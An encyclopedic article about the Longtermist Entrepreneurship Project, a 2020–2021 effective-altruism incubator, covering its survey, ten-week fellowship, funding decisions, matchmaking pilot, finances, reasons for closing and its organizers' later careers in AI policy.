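# The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship and why its organizers wound it down

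## What the project was and what it set out to do

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship (LE) Project tried to find out how best to help people start organizations that would benefit the long-term future. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it from April 2020 to May 2021, mainly with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They surveyed and interviewed possible founders and tried out three small programmes, including a ten-week fellowship that gave the project the name most people know it by. Most of what outsiders can learn about the project comes from *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship*, a retrospective the three posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 August 2021.

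### Longtermism and entrepreneurship

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future of humanity is a key moral priority. Its advocates reason that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them, and that present choices can change how their lives go. A longtermist donor might therefore fund work to prevent a pandemic that could end civilization, even if the same money would save more lives this year elsewhere. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement and network of funders and organizations that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA is broader than longtermism, and many of its members give to global health charities instead.

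The organizers used "longtermist entrepreneurship" to mean starting nonprofits, companies or smaller projects that would benefit the long-term future. Participants leaned towards nonprofits. In the comments under their post, the organizers attributed this to nonprofits offering the most obvious neglected opportunities for doing good. They said a longtermist might found an organization that works on a problem directly, by developing a technology, doing research or pressing for a policy change, or one that helps other people work on the problem, for instance by training experts in biosecurity policy. EA meta projects are of the second kind, because they build up the EA or longtermist community rather than work directly on a problem such as AI risk.

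The boundaries of the category stayed vague. A reader who posts as An1lam asked whether SpaceX, fusion startups and psychedelics research would count. Leung replied at length to the other points in that comment but did not answer the question.

### Incubators, accelerators and foundries

An incubator helps people start organizations, often before they have an idea or a co-founder. Within EA, for example, Charity Entrepreneurship supports people who want to launch new charities.

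An accelerator helps existing organizations grow. The Terry College of Business defines accelerators as "fixed-term, cohort-based educational programs for startups" in *New research evaluates design of startup accelerators*. A group of young companies goes through the program together and leaves on a set date. Y Combinator, which backed Dropbox and Airbnb early on, is the usual example.

A foundry develops ideas itself and launches organizations to carry them out. Idealab, which Bill Gross founded in 1996, has started more than 75 companies in roughly this way. The Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organization, later took a similar approach to risks from AI. Ben Snodin, who worked on the team, recalls that it gathered and ranked project ideas, turned the best ones into concrete proposals and looked for founders.

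People use the terms "incubator", "accelerator" and "foundry" loosely, and the organizers themselves class Y Combinator with "startup incubators", but each model depends on something different. An incubator needs capable people who are willing to found something, an accelerator needs existing startups, and a foundry needs staff with good judgment about ideas. In 2020 nobody knew which of these longtermism had enough of.

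The LE Project's fellowship was a form of incubation, since fellows arrived without being tied to an idea. Leung also advised three existing startups, which was acceleration. A matchmaking pilot came closer to a foundry. The team picked ideas from existing lists, found an "idea patron" for each (a respected member of the EA community who would advise whoever took the idea on) and then looked for a founder. When a commenter asked whether the team had been aiming for successful projects, many projects or information, the organizers chose information. They wrote that they were trying to learn rather than to "optimise for early success".

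### Names, team and sponsor

The project went by several names, and older references to it can be misleading. The organizers usually call the whole effort the LE Project. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for "a longtermist project incubator". Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists the second grant as *Centre for Effective Altruism — Longtermist Incubator* and gives its purpose as incubating an organization to foster EA and longtermist entrepreneurship. That wording suggests that the funders had a lasting organization in mind, not only a year of experiments.

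The name "Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship" comes from a different funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to longtermist projects. In November 2020 Leung asked it for up to $200,000 to seed whatever came out of the fellowship. The fund's *May 2021* grant report uses the name for the fellowship itself, whose fellows submitted proposals in December 2020. On 29 May 2021 volunteer editors of the EA Forum created a topic page that applied the name to an incubator that ran from April 2020 through May 2021 (Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, 2021). Those dates cover the whole project, of which the fellowship took up ten weeks.

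Between one and three people worked on the project over its life. Leung and colleagues estimate the team's combined effort as roughly equivalent to two people working full time for a year, not counting the hours of the fellows and other participants.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2012, acted as the project's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives grants for a project and provides it with a legal entity and administrative support, so a new team doesn't have to set up its own charity before it knows whether the project will last. Open Philanthropy therefore made its grants for Leung's work to CEA. In its review of 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) named the "Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project" among the projects that would benefit from improvements to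 its finance, personnel and grantmaking systems.

Sponsorship of this kind need not involve much control. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has said that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization within the same legal entity, has its own leadership and makes its own decisions, while CEA provides operational support. The LE Project had its own leader and its own grants, so its relationship with CEA was probably similar. Nothing in the retrospective suggests that CEA directed the pilots.

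The project never had a public website, so few people outside the EA network would have come across it at the time. The organizers explained in the comments that it would have taken work to word a site carefully enough to avoid overhyping entrepreneurship or pushing any one version of it, and that they could manage without one for the time being. They would have built one if the project had continued.

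### The goal

Beyond launching a few organizations, Leung and colleagues wanted a "robust ecosystem" for longtermist entrepreneurship. They defined this as one in which people regularly start high-impact, risk-conscious organizations that fill important gaps in longtermist work, and the longtermist community puts solutions into practice at least as fast as it comes up with them.

"Risk-conscious" refers to downside risk, the chance that a project does active harm rather than just losing its funders' money. For example, a clumsy project on biological risk might spread dangerous information, or discourage anyone competent from trying the same thing later. The organizers thought the possible harm from a longtermist venture could equal or exceed the possible benefit, and they wanted founders to take this more seriously than founders usually do. Leung did not take this to mean avoiding every risky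 project, and wrote in the comments that a worry about excessive caution had been one of the motives for starting the LE Project.

The organizers named three indicators of a robust ecosystem:

- **Talent.** The community has enough people to act on its ideas, and ways of producing more founders in future.
- **Ideas.** Members generate promising ideas, pass them to people who might carry them out, and can judge which ones deserve it.
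- **Funding.** Funders bet on promising ventures, and founders know how to reach the money.

The indicators are sensible but imprecise. None has a number, a baseline or a date, so the team could never have declared the ecosystem robust or measured its progress toward that goal. That is forgivable for a year of exploration, but it means one can't judge the project by whether it hit its target.

The indicators also depend on one another. Funders will not back a venture if they doubt the founder, and whether an idea is worth pursuing may depend on who is available to pursue it. The second condition in the definition, putting solutions into practice as fast as they appear, makes most sense if there is a backlog of good ideas waiting for people. The organizers seem to have assumed something like this at first, since they later reported that the pool of ideas was smaller and less developed than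 they had expected.

New fields often attract people on their own when there is money and there are problems to solve, but the organizers believed that this might not happen soon in the ecosystem of 2020 without incubation programmes. They say they based this belief on their own experience and on conversations with longtermists and other members of the EA community. They cite no count of organizations founded per year and no comparison with another field, so their diagnosis was informed opinion. They were well placed to form one, but they were also proposing to supply the remedy.

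A shortage of experienced founders could plausibly sustain itself, because people who have never founded an organization struggle to get backing for an ambitious one, and so few gain the experience. When An1lam objected that an incubator shouldn't require experienced founders, Leung agreed that the shortage of them was the whole problem the project had been trying to solve. After a year of surveys and interviews, the organizers had some evidence of the talent shortage. They still saw no particular reason to expect it to resolve itself in the coming years, though that forecast remained a judgment.

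### Where AI came in

AI risk was one area among several. The organizers defined their field to include specific longtermist areas such as AI risk and biological risk, along with projects to make civilization more resilient to disasters and some EA and longtermist meta projects. Plans for an AI safety research group, a food stockpile or a talent programme would all have been within the remit.

The organizers also thought of the field as wider than existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They pointed out that some ideas might help the long-term future without lowering that risk. When assessing people, they counted someone as having longtermist experience if that person had worked for at least a year or two in a relevant area, such as AI safety or biological risk, and could contribute to it.

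The funding records fit this broad remit. Open Philanthropy filed its grants under growing the community of people who research humanity's long-run future, rather than under AI. The only fellow who accepted seed funding, Josh Jacobson, proposed to study practical measures such as improving air quality and preparing for earthquakes or nuclear war. People who wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund directly, without joining an entrepreneurship programme. The fund's report on Jacobson's grant also lists $35,000 for John Wentworth's independent alignment research and up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new research group at Cambridge.

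The LE Project did not specialize in AI safety, unlike some startup programmes that exist now. The LessWrong resource list *ai safety and entrepreneurship* includes Catalyze Impact, which incubates new AI safety organizations and accepts people who do not yet have an idea, and the Seldon Accelerator, which focuses on risks from advanced AI.

### The retrospective as a source

The retrospective is the organizers' account of their own work, and it is franker than such accounts tend to be. They say that the fellowship fell short of what they intended, that they had blind spots about their fellows, and that they are unsure they were the right team. The three of them also say they disagree about how promising incubation is, and the post, written as "we", does not spell out some of their differences.

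The post names five reviewers. At least two of them, Jacobson and Jonas Vollmer, were involved in the events it describes. Vollmer sat on the panel that awarded Jacobson's grant. Their review probably made the post more accurate, but it was not independent.

Outside records confirm the post's outline of the project, including the sponsor, the main grants and the composition of the funding panel. The post gives the second Open Philanthropy grant as $500,000, which is now out of date. Open Philanthropy lists it as $48,736, after $451,264 was returned in March 2023.

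Those records contain much less about what happened inside the pilots. The organizers never published the ideas the fellows worked on, so their central judgments are hard to check. For example, they write that few people seemed able to pull off very ambitious projects, but readers cannot see the proposals to judge whether their standard was reasonable. Outsiders also cannot tell how many fellows considered an idea about AI. Clifford offered to email a longer retrospective with private details, and separate write-ups of the individual programmes, to people who would find them useful for their work.

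## What the pilots did and what they found

The team began by finding out who its users would be, and went on with that research while it ran its three small programmes.

### The June 2020 survey

In June 2020 the organizers sent out two questionnaires to gauge demand. More than 250 people who saw themselves as current or possible longtermist entrepreneurs replied, and many said they would be interested in a programme. The team got about 100 more names through word of mouth and 80,000 Hours over the year, and its contact database eventually held over 400.

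The organizers describe the respondents as strongly aligned with longtermist aims and moderately entrepreneurial. Most had shown some early initiative but had no strong record of founding things or of working in a longtermist field. Fewer than 25, less than one in ten, had a strong record in both, even though the respondents had selected themselves for interest in the subject.

The organizers promoted the survey only moderately and suspected that they had missed a lot of people, so 250 is probably a minimum for the number interested. It's harder to guess how a wider survey would have changed the proportion with experience in both fields, because the missing people could have been busy founders who ignore questionnaires or students on the edge of the EA network.

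The team also hoped to learn which programme to run. It sorted respondents into "user groups" by shared traits and looked for a programme that clearly suited one of the groups, but didn't find one. Respondents were interested in an idea database, a Slack workspace for longtermist entrepreneurs and one-to-one coaching. They said they were held back by a lack of access to funding or of time to work on their ideas. It's easy to say yes to free coaching in a questionnaire, so their interest in these services is weak evidence that they would have used them.

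### Forty interviews

In early 2021, after the fellowship had finished, the organizers interviewed 40 potential founders in depth. Most came from the survey and others through referrals. The organizers grouped them by entrepreneurial record, expertise in a longtermist field and how embedded they were in EA, then looked for needs shared within each group.

In the interviews, however, most people said they were not short of funding, though some said they didn't know how to get it without already being well connected. The organizers tentatively concluded that people had trouble reaching the money, rather than that there was too little of it, and thought the question deserved more work. This matters for programme design because introducing someone to a funder costs much less than giving them a grant. The interviews are the better guide here, despite their smaller sample, because an interviewer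 can ask what someone means by "access to funding".

The organizers concluded that people were more often held back by having no clear structure for pursuing a venture and no good advisers to help them think through ideas. Interviewees were keenest on programmes where they could meet peers, find ideas and have someone hold them to account. The autumn fellowship had already offered all three to some extent.

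The organizers report that the interviews agreed with the survey about how many experienced people were available. Most interviewees had also answered the survey, so the interviews don't independently confirm its results. The organizers estimated that one to three dozen people had a record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism. They found the people they were most excited about too rare to build a programme around.

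No group stood out as the right one to serve, but the organizers thought two might be worth trying. One was highly entrepreneurial people, usually from the tech industry, who were new to EA and looking for their next startup idea. The other was operations generalists from within EA, often with experience building local communities, who might start EA meta projects. A commenter asked how the generalists could be promising when the team also wanted deep experience in fields such as AI and biology. Clifford answered that building the EA community doesn't require that kind of expertise.

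### Advice to three existing startups

Leung spent part of the summer of 2020 advising three existing longtermist startups. She held strategy sessions on their theory of change (the steps by which an organization expects its work to have an effect), how to measure their impact, and community strategy. She also offered help with hiring, introductions to mentors, and coaching, which only some of the startups took up.

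Leung stopped offering the help even though the startups rated it as very useful. She thought the sessions mostly brought forward discussions that the teams would have had without her, so she judged their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, to be low. The weak demand for hiring help and mentors suggested to her that the teams were managing well enough in those areas.

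Leung also couldn't find many more suitable clients. The organizers estimated that there were fewer than 20 longtermist startups, and she knew of few that were both very promising and unable to find reasonable support elsewhere. Even her three clients could probably have found support elsewhere, and most of them did. One-to-one advice would also have been hard to scale.

This is one adviser's judgment of three cases, with no comparison group. But Leung's clients praised the service, which gave her good reason to view it favorably, so her verdict against it is more credible. The difference between their praise and her verdict is also a reason to be careful with the fellowship's satisfaction scores.

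### The autumn 2020 fellowship

The fellowship took in ten people for ten weeks. They spent an average of 16 hours a week exploring and testing ideas. The team provided weekly coaching, optional peer coaching, structured meetings of the whole group, materials on how to find and test ideas, and introductions to advisers. Leung wrote in the comments that standard startup practice had shaped much of the curriculum, and that the advisers included experts in particular fields and experienced entrepreneurs, some of whom had little involvement in EA.

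The organizers chose a part-time format because they wanted to test some version of the idea quickly. People could commit at short notice without dropping everything else, and the team could build a stripped-back programme while keeping some capacity for other experiments. They said that if they had run it again, they would almost certainly have explored a full-time version.

The programme cost about $80,000, of which $50,000 paid for staff time and $30,000 for fellows' stipends. It also took about 1,300 hours of staff and adviser time. The nine fellows worked 16 hours a week for ten weeks, or 1,440 hours in total, so each hour of a fellow's work took nearly an hour of staff or adviser time. This was an expensive way to support nine part-time founders, though a first run has set-up costs that later runs can spread.

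One of the ten entrants dropped out. The other nine made up seven groups, with two pairs of co-founders and five people working alone. The organizers write that all seven groups pitched for up to $100,000 in seed funding, but then that only five applied, so two apparently presented an idea without asking for money. The panel turned down two of the five and made some kind of offer to the other three, and one person accepted.

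The organizers thought the pilot had confirmed their basic assumptions that people wanted to take part, could find the time and could make progress on ideas, but they wrote that it "fell short of the intended outcomes". For another round, they suggested more working hours, more attention to the social side and a higher priority for matching co-founders. They also considered giving each fellowship a theme, supplying vetted ideas or choosing more senior fellows.

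The organizers report that the fellows were enthusiastic, with an average "net promoter score" of 8. They almost certainly mean that the average answer was 8 out of 10. Companies calculate a net promoter score by asking customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product, then subtracting the percentage who answer 6 or below from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. The result can range from −100 to 100, so a score of 8 would be lukewarm. A single survey of ten or fewer people couldn't produce that score, because each person counts for at least ten percentage points.

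That is a good score, although if every fellow had answered exactly 8, the true net promoter score would have been zero. It also measures only whether people would recommend the fellowship, and a fellow could sincerely recommend ten weeks of coaching and good company without being any closer to founding an organization.

### The funding panel and its three offers

Claire Zabel, Jonas Vollmer, Kit Harris and Sjir Hoeijmakers judged the applications. Zabel was also the grant investigator for Open Philanthropy's funding of the LE Project, so she was assessing the output of a programme whose funding she had handled. Vollmer worked at EA Funds, which houses the Long-Term Future Fund. The results show no sign that these ties made the panel generous.

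| Recipient | Purpose | First payment | Possible renewal | Position in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Jacobson | Research into physical-world interventions to improve productivity and safeguard life | $53,000 for six months | $53,000 | Accepted and working on it |
| A team | Exploring EA field building, including outreach around EA books | $30,000 for three months | $30,000 | Unlikely to accept; chose other work that built career capital |
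| One person | Runway for a career transition | $16,000, by invitation to apply | None mentioned | Unlikely to accept; found a job in a related area |

The panel's three offers were for one individual's research, a three-month exploration and a career transition. As the organizers describe them, none was for an AI project. They don't name the field of the career transition, so it might have had some connection with AI, but the money was to help a person change jobs. None of the offers was for launching an organization with a settled plan, either. That is more informative than the number of offers, because the programme was meant to produce founders.

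The organizers say the sums were small and the funding periods short because the funding panel didn't fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work on their own after the fellowship, and preferred to check in frequently. Looking back, the organizers admitted to "blindspots in our enthusiasm for fellows" and said they hadn't fully challenged the fellows on the limits of their expertise.

A commenter named Michael asked whether grants ten times as large might have persuaded the two reluctant recipients, and pointed out that longtermist funders as a whole could afford to make such grants routinely. The organizers replied that they didn't know whether more money would have changed anyone's mind, but that the panel had not been short of funds, with more than $300,000 set aside.

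They added that the panel offered the individual a small sum to discourage the original idea and support a career change instead, but offered the team more than it had asked for. Both plans were open-ended rather than specific ventures, so the panel was uncertain what the recipients would do and kept both amounts fairly low. Michael took this to mean that the funders hadn't wanted one of the recipients to go ahead. The organizers corrected him, saying that the panel did want that person to go ahead, but with a different plan from the one pitched.

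This answers most of Michael's question. The panel didn't believe in the individual's venture, so it was never likely to offer more money, and the team turned down more than it had requested. The length of the grant may have mattered more than its size. Every team was a pair, so $30,000 for three months came to about $5,000 a month for each person, with nothing guaranteed afterwards. Jacobson's offer came to about $8,800 a month for six months. Someone choosing between three months of exploration and a job could reasonably take the job, and a longer grant might have changed that decision even at the same monthly rate. The panel's caution and the fellows' reluctance may therefore have reinforced each other, though the organizers describe the fellows' reasons only briefly.

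### Josh Jacobson's grant and what followed

The records of the one accepted grant don't match. The organizers say Jacobson received $53,000, with the possibility of another $53,000 after six months of full-time work. The Long-Term Future Fund lists half of each amount, $26,500 with a further $26,500 earmarked for later.

The larger figure doesn't look like a mistake. In a footnote on the project's spending, the organizers say they had earmarked another $129,000 for fellows. The two offers that nobody had taken up, including the team's renewal, total $76,000, and a $53,000 renewal for Jacobson accounts for exactly the rest. The panel also had more than $300,000 to award, but the Long-Term Future Fund had made only $200,000 available, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere. METR's staff profile *Josh Jacobson* refers to his time "on an OpenPhil/LTFF grant". Most likely, Open Philanthropy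 and the Long-Term Future Fund each paid half, though the organizers don't say so.

Jacobson called the work "derisking research" and directed readers of his profile on the forum LessWrong to the site derisked.org. According to LessWrong's *Derisking* tag page, he created the tag and applied it to three of his own posts from the first half of 2021. One was a long guide to second citizenships and residencies. Another estimated how far American drivers travel for each one-in-a-million chance of death. In the third, he looked for people to join a trip to Panama to secure residency before the rules changed. The guide appeared in February, before the fund's listed payout date of 2 April, so the grant may not have supported all three posts.

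Jacobson made quick estimates to look for what he called "whales", meaning risks or opportunities much larger than most others he might investigate. He counted diet and exercise as well-known whales and thought air quality might be a neglected one. He had expected road safety to qualify too, but he estimated that driving over the next ten years would shorten an average 30-year-old American's life by only about 17 days. He doubted his advice could save even five of those days, since his readers probably already wore seat belts and drove sober, so he set the subject aside. In July 2023 he added a note that telling people to ride in SUVs or vans instead of sedans might be worthwhile after all.

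Other investigations ended in much the same way. He had an idea for a version of Google Maps that would choose the safest route, and tested it by checking whether drivers would be safer if they avoided highways. But American interstates had a lower death rate than other roads in 2019, with one death for about every 180 million miles driven, compared with one for every 104 million. In August 2021 he published a spreadsheet that estimates how long a person can stay in the sun without burning. In *A better time until sunburn calculator* he called it better than the alternatives but still bad, because he had only lightly vetted the studies behind it and many of the results held only under limited conditions.

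Jacobson's work is candid and some of it is useful, but most of it concerns the safety of individual readers, and its connection with the long-term future was indirect. The organizers wrote that he planned to help longtermists carry out the worthwhile interventions, so the benefit would presumably come from keeping those people alive and productive. He did have preliminary estimates for nuclear risk and air quality, and firmer ones for smoke detectors and HPV vaccination.

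He soon moved on to running other people's organizations. He was interim chief operating officer of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, in 2022 and early 2023, according to its profile page *Josh Jacobson*. He later worked in operations at METR, which evaluates AI models. He is now chief operating officer of the Future of Life Foundation, according to *Josh Jacobson*, a profile from MATS, an AI safety training programme on whose board he sits. The foundation resembles what the LE Project's organizers called a foundry. Its job advertisement *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead* describes a plan to identify gaps, recruit and fund founders, and help create an average of about three to five organizations a year.

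The fellowship deserves little credit for this career. Jacobson, the only fellow who took the panel's money, had already worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and an organization attached to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His long record inside the network may be part of why the panel trusted him with six months of funding.

### Matchmaking in spring 2021

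For its last pilot, the team started with ideas and then looked for people to pursue them. It chose 15 ideas from a master list compiled from several published and private lists. Most had received little vetting, and their descriptions ranged from one sentence to a few paragraphs. To be chosen, an idea had to look promising to start at the time, have a suitable patron, and not require a huge amount of specialist knowledge from the team or the founder. The last condition probably excluded some of the harder projects in AI and biology, so the results may not apply to such projects.

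The team asked each patron what it would take to get the idea started, then searched for promising founders and approached them. It contacted about 50 people. Only one of the 15 ideas got as far as a patron evaluating candidates.

Possible founders responded better than the organizers had expected. The organizers report that 90% of the 50 people they contacted replied, 22% were happy to advise and 24% applied to be the founder. That means about 10 or 11 people offered advice and 11 or 12 applied, depending on whether the last two percentages refer to the 45 who replied or to all 50. Either way, there were fewer applicants than ideas. The organizers say they identified at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialized experience, but identifying a candidate is easier than getting one to apply. An application is still better evidence of interest than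 a survey response, because it takes effort and is for a particular project.

The figures for patrons are less clear. Of the potential patrons contacted, 80% were interested in working with the team. The organizers say that 44% decided it was the wrong time to commit and 22% lost enthusiasm for their ideas on closer discussion. They don't say how many patrons they contacted, or whether the last two percentages refer to all of them or only the interested ones. Four out of nine is 44% and two out of nine is 22%, so the group may have been very small. Assuming the two percentages don't overlap, about a third of the interested patrons remained if the percentages refer only to them, but only about one in seven of all those contacted remained if they refer to everyone.

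Closer discussion also showed that little work had gone into the ideas. Many looked good at first glance, but a team would have to spend time on them before anyone could judge them. The organizers decided that some should wait several years and that others needed a research project before a founder took them on. They found few that were obviously good, ready to start and backed by a patron.

The organizers nevertheless called the pilot promising, which fairly describes how people responded, but they name no organization that came out of it. Some of the ideas stalled for a reason unrelated to their quality. Most patrons were keenest on a scheme that would keep supporting the founder after the match, and the team couldn't promise that because it didn't know how long it would exist.

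## Why the project closed

The organizers shut the project down in May 2021, the same spring as the matchmaking pilot. They give staffing as the main reason and add that one founder was uncertain about the programme's value.

### The three founders' decisions

One founder left in autumn 2020 for an unexpected job that they thought would do more good. Another decided to go to graduate school. The third didn't want to be a sole founder. The organizers attribute these decisions mostly to personal circumstances but concede that some or all of the three might have stayed "if the work had been more promising or tractable".

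This concession makes it hard to separate staffing from the merits of the project. The founder who took the job judged it better than the project, but that is only a relative judgment, since people leave good projects for better jobs. In one place, the organizers also describe the doubts more broadly, as uncertainty about both the project's direction and its value, and don't limit them to one founder.

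They don't say who left for which reason, but Kagan may have been the founder who chose graduate school. The Berkman Klein Center's *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking* lists her in Harvard Law School's class of 2024. An American law degree normally takes three years, so she probably enrolled a few months after the project closed.

It's harder to tell Leung and Clifford apart. Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), but she was still applying for money for the fellowship in November 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), which covers the year to June 2021, lists her as director of a project called "Long-Term Incubator". She may have stayed until the end or led the project for only part of that year. The same entry dates her directorship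 from April 2019, a year before the organizers say the project began, so it isn't reliable enough to settle the question.

The project could have continued after the departures if someone had taken over, but the organizers don't say whether they looked for a new co-founder. A search would have been difficult, because they thought very few people had the background to run an incubator and doubted that they had it themselves. They had also come to believe that several organizations should divide up the project's broad mandate, so they no longer recommended the plan a successor would have inherited.

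### The accounts

The project did not close for lack of money. Open Philanthropy gave $180,000 in February 2020 to help with the incubator's preliminary costs, and another $500,000 that September. The Long-Term Future Fund made up to $200,000 available for pass-through grants, which the project would pass on to individual founders. In August 2021 the organizers put total spending so far at $300,000, including staff time and pass-through grants.

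The project used less than a tenth of the second grant and returned the other $451,264 to Open Philanthropy in March 2023. Perhaps $100,000 of the returned money had probably been meant for fellows, but that still left about $350,000 for running the project. Apart from Josh Jacobson's first payment of $53,000, the year had cost about $247,000. The team could have continued at the same pace for more than another year without raising more money.

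Funders weren't short of money either. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Three funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism were in deficit at the end of June 2021, but the incubator's fund was not one of them.

The figures don't fully reconcile, however:

| Source | Committed | Kept by the project or paid to Jacobson |
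|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, February 2020 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, September 2020 | $500,000 | $48,736 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, for pass-through grants | Up to $200,000 | $26,500 |
| Total | Up to $880,000 | $255,236 |

The total is about $45,000 less than the $300,000 the organizers reported spending. The last amount in the table is half of Jacobson's first payment, and the Long-Term Future Fund confirms that "Open Philanthropy's grant" covered the other half. If that phrase refers to a separate grant rather than one of the two in the table, the gap shrinks to about $18,000, which could be rounding. Otherwise, the organizers may have rounded more loosely, counted staff time that someone else paid for, or had other income they don't mention. Jacobson's possible second payment can't close the gap, because it would have added at least as much to spending as to income.

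The Long-Term Future Fund reports that the panel approved up to $182,000 in pass-through grants for fellows, which equals Jacobson's first payment plus the $129,000 still earmarked.

Open Philanthropy got its money back 22 months after the project closed, so it didn't end the project by taking back the grant. Neither it nor the organizers explain the delay. An informal loss of enthusiasm by the funder would be harder to detect. There is no sign that Claire Zabel discouraged the team in conversation, though she could easily have done so: she handled both grants, sat on the fellows' funding panel, and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received the grant money. The organizers thanked her and Open Philanthropy for their support.

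### Weak results

Disappointing results are a more plausible explanation. Seven fellows working on five projects asked for $464,500 in total. The panel approved up to 39% of that, and only Jacobson accepted an offer.

The panel had reservations even about Jacobson's project. Jonas Vollmer, who explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund report, voted for the grant because Jacobson had detailed ideas, a plan to produce results quickly and a related earlier project that seemed to have gone well. But Vollmer worried that the research might lead longtermist organizations to spend too much time on small risks, such as earthquakes in San Francisco. He put the chance of an earthquake at about 2% a year, expected one to kill about 0.03% of the population, and guessed that precautions could prevent 30% of those deaths, which makes the preventable risk about two in a million per person per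 year. He also worried that detailed reports on personal safety would make readers anxious out of proportion to the danger, as had seemed to happen to some people in the EA community during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The fellowship's most successful applicant won support for a project that one of its backers thought might waste people's time. The three organizers called the pilots "weakly positive" overall but disagreed about how promising incubation was. Clearer successes might have persuaded the third founder to look for a new partner, or given the founder with the job offer a reason to turn it down.

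The order of events limits how much the results can explain the closure, though. The first founder left in the autumn, probably before the panel judged the fellows' December proposals. Whoever remained went on to run the interviews and the matchmaking pilot, so the fellowship had probably not convinced them to stop. The founder who chose graduate school may also have had to apply before the matchmaking pilot produced any results, since many courses that start in the autumn close applications in the winter.

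The staffing problem also worsened the results of the matchmaking pilot, the team's last. Because its future was uncertain, the team could not promise the continuing support that most patrons wanted.

The sponsor's records add little. The Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees' report, approved in March 2022, lists the past year's achievements for five of the charity's programmes, including 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, but none for the incubator. The trustees may have thought it had achieved little, or seen no need to describe a small project that had closed ten months earlier.

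Weak results probably contributed to the closure, given the organizers' concession. It's hard to say how much, because none of the three has published an account of their own decision.

### A planned end

The organizers may also have planned from the start to run the project for only a year. They said they wanted to learn rather than to optimize for early success, so it would have been reasonable to stop once they had learned enough.

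But other evidence suggests that they hoped to continue. The purpose Good Ventures recorded for the September 2020 grant points to a lasting organization, and the $500,000 would have paid for about two years of work at the project's rate of spending.

The organizers' reasons for closing would also make little sense if they had set an end date in advance. Nobody would have needed to decline the role of sole founder if the project was about to finish anyway. And if the team had always planned to stop in May 2021, it could have told the matchmaking advisers so, instead of being unsure how long the incubator would last.

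Because the LE Project aimed to learn, its organizers may still have found it easier to close. They could stop between pilots and write up most of what they had found. An organization with staff, beneficiaries and a record of annual programmes would have had more to lose.

### What remained

In August 2021, the organizers still had their database of contacts and the unpublished write-ups that Clifford offered to share. The fellowship's Slack workspace, one way for fellows to keep in touch, was no longer in use.

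The three also offered to help anyone thinking of starting a longtermist incubator. They published a form and promised to follow up with most people who expressed serious interest, by giving advice, making introductions and asking about their plans. This was a much narrower service than the project had provided, because it was for people who wanted to run incubators and not for those who wanted to start other organizations, such as an AI safety research group.

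Kagan kept working on the shortage of developed ideas. With Owen Cotton-Barratt and Damon Binder, she was organizing workshops on what the world should be like in 10 to 20 years and what that implied for which projects to launch now.

### What the organizers did next

All three later worked on AI policy or safety, and none of them appears to have run another incubator. Leung became governance lead at OpenAI, according to *Jade Leung*, a profile from GovAI, the AI governance research centre she had earlier helped to found. An undated speaker biography from the AI Summit London, also titled *Jade Leung*, adds that she was a partner at Apollo Projects, where she worked on early-stage investing. It doesn't show whether she worked there before or after the LE Project.

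She then joined the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* describes her task as helping the country benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She moved to part-time work at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and two advisory posts in Britain, as vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the AI Security Institute, so she did go on to help build a new organization,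 though inside a government and with public money.

Clifford worked with the British government on its AI Safety Summit and on the same institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to GovAI, Clifford also wrote an explainer on AI safety techniques and was project manager for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which involved thirty countries. In an undated profile, Clifford instead reports working as a product manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the project's old sponsor. Clifford had also founded a startup that arranged charitable giving through workplaces and been an early employee of Founders Pledge, which is more startup experience than the organizers' doubts about their background might suggest.

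Kagan went into American AI policy after law school. By January 2026 she was a senior policy adviser at the US Department of Commerce. She is also an AI fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Her profile there, *Rebecca Kagan*, mentions a background in "social innovation" but not the LE Project.

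## The organizers' lessons, the objections and the record of later incubators

Leung and colleagues wrote their lessons mainly for people who might start another incubator. They thought somebody should work in this area but warned that hype could attract people without the right background. An1lam, whose comment also included the opinions of another forum user, AppliedDivinityStudies, feared the warnings would put off founders too. The comment argued that the organizers demanded too much experience and worried too much about harm, and that their programme had looked more like a typical EA activity than an entrepreneurial one.

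### How much experience founders need

The organizers thought that too few people had a track record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship, and trusted very few people to carry out ambitious projects in fields such as AI or biology. An1lam answered that people who founded successful EA organizations had often never founded one before. For example, Nick Bostrom had not practised on an earlier version of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and An1lam believed the same was true of the founders of GiveWell and CEA.

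Leung largely agreed. She said the team had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organization right away. The team recommended communities and foundries partly because they could make up for that inexperience.

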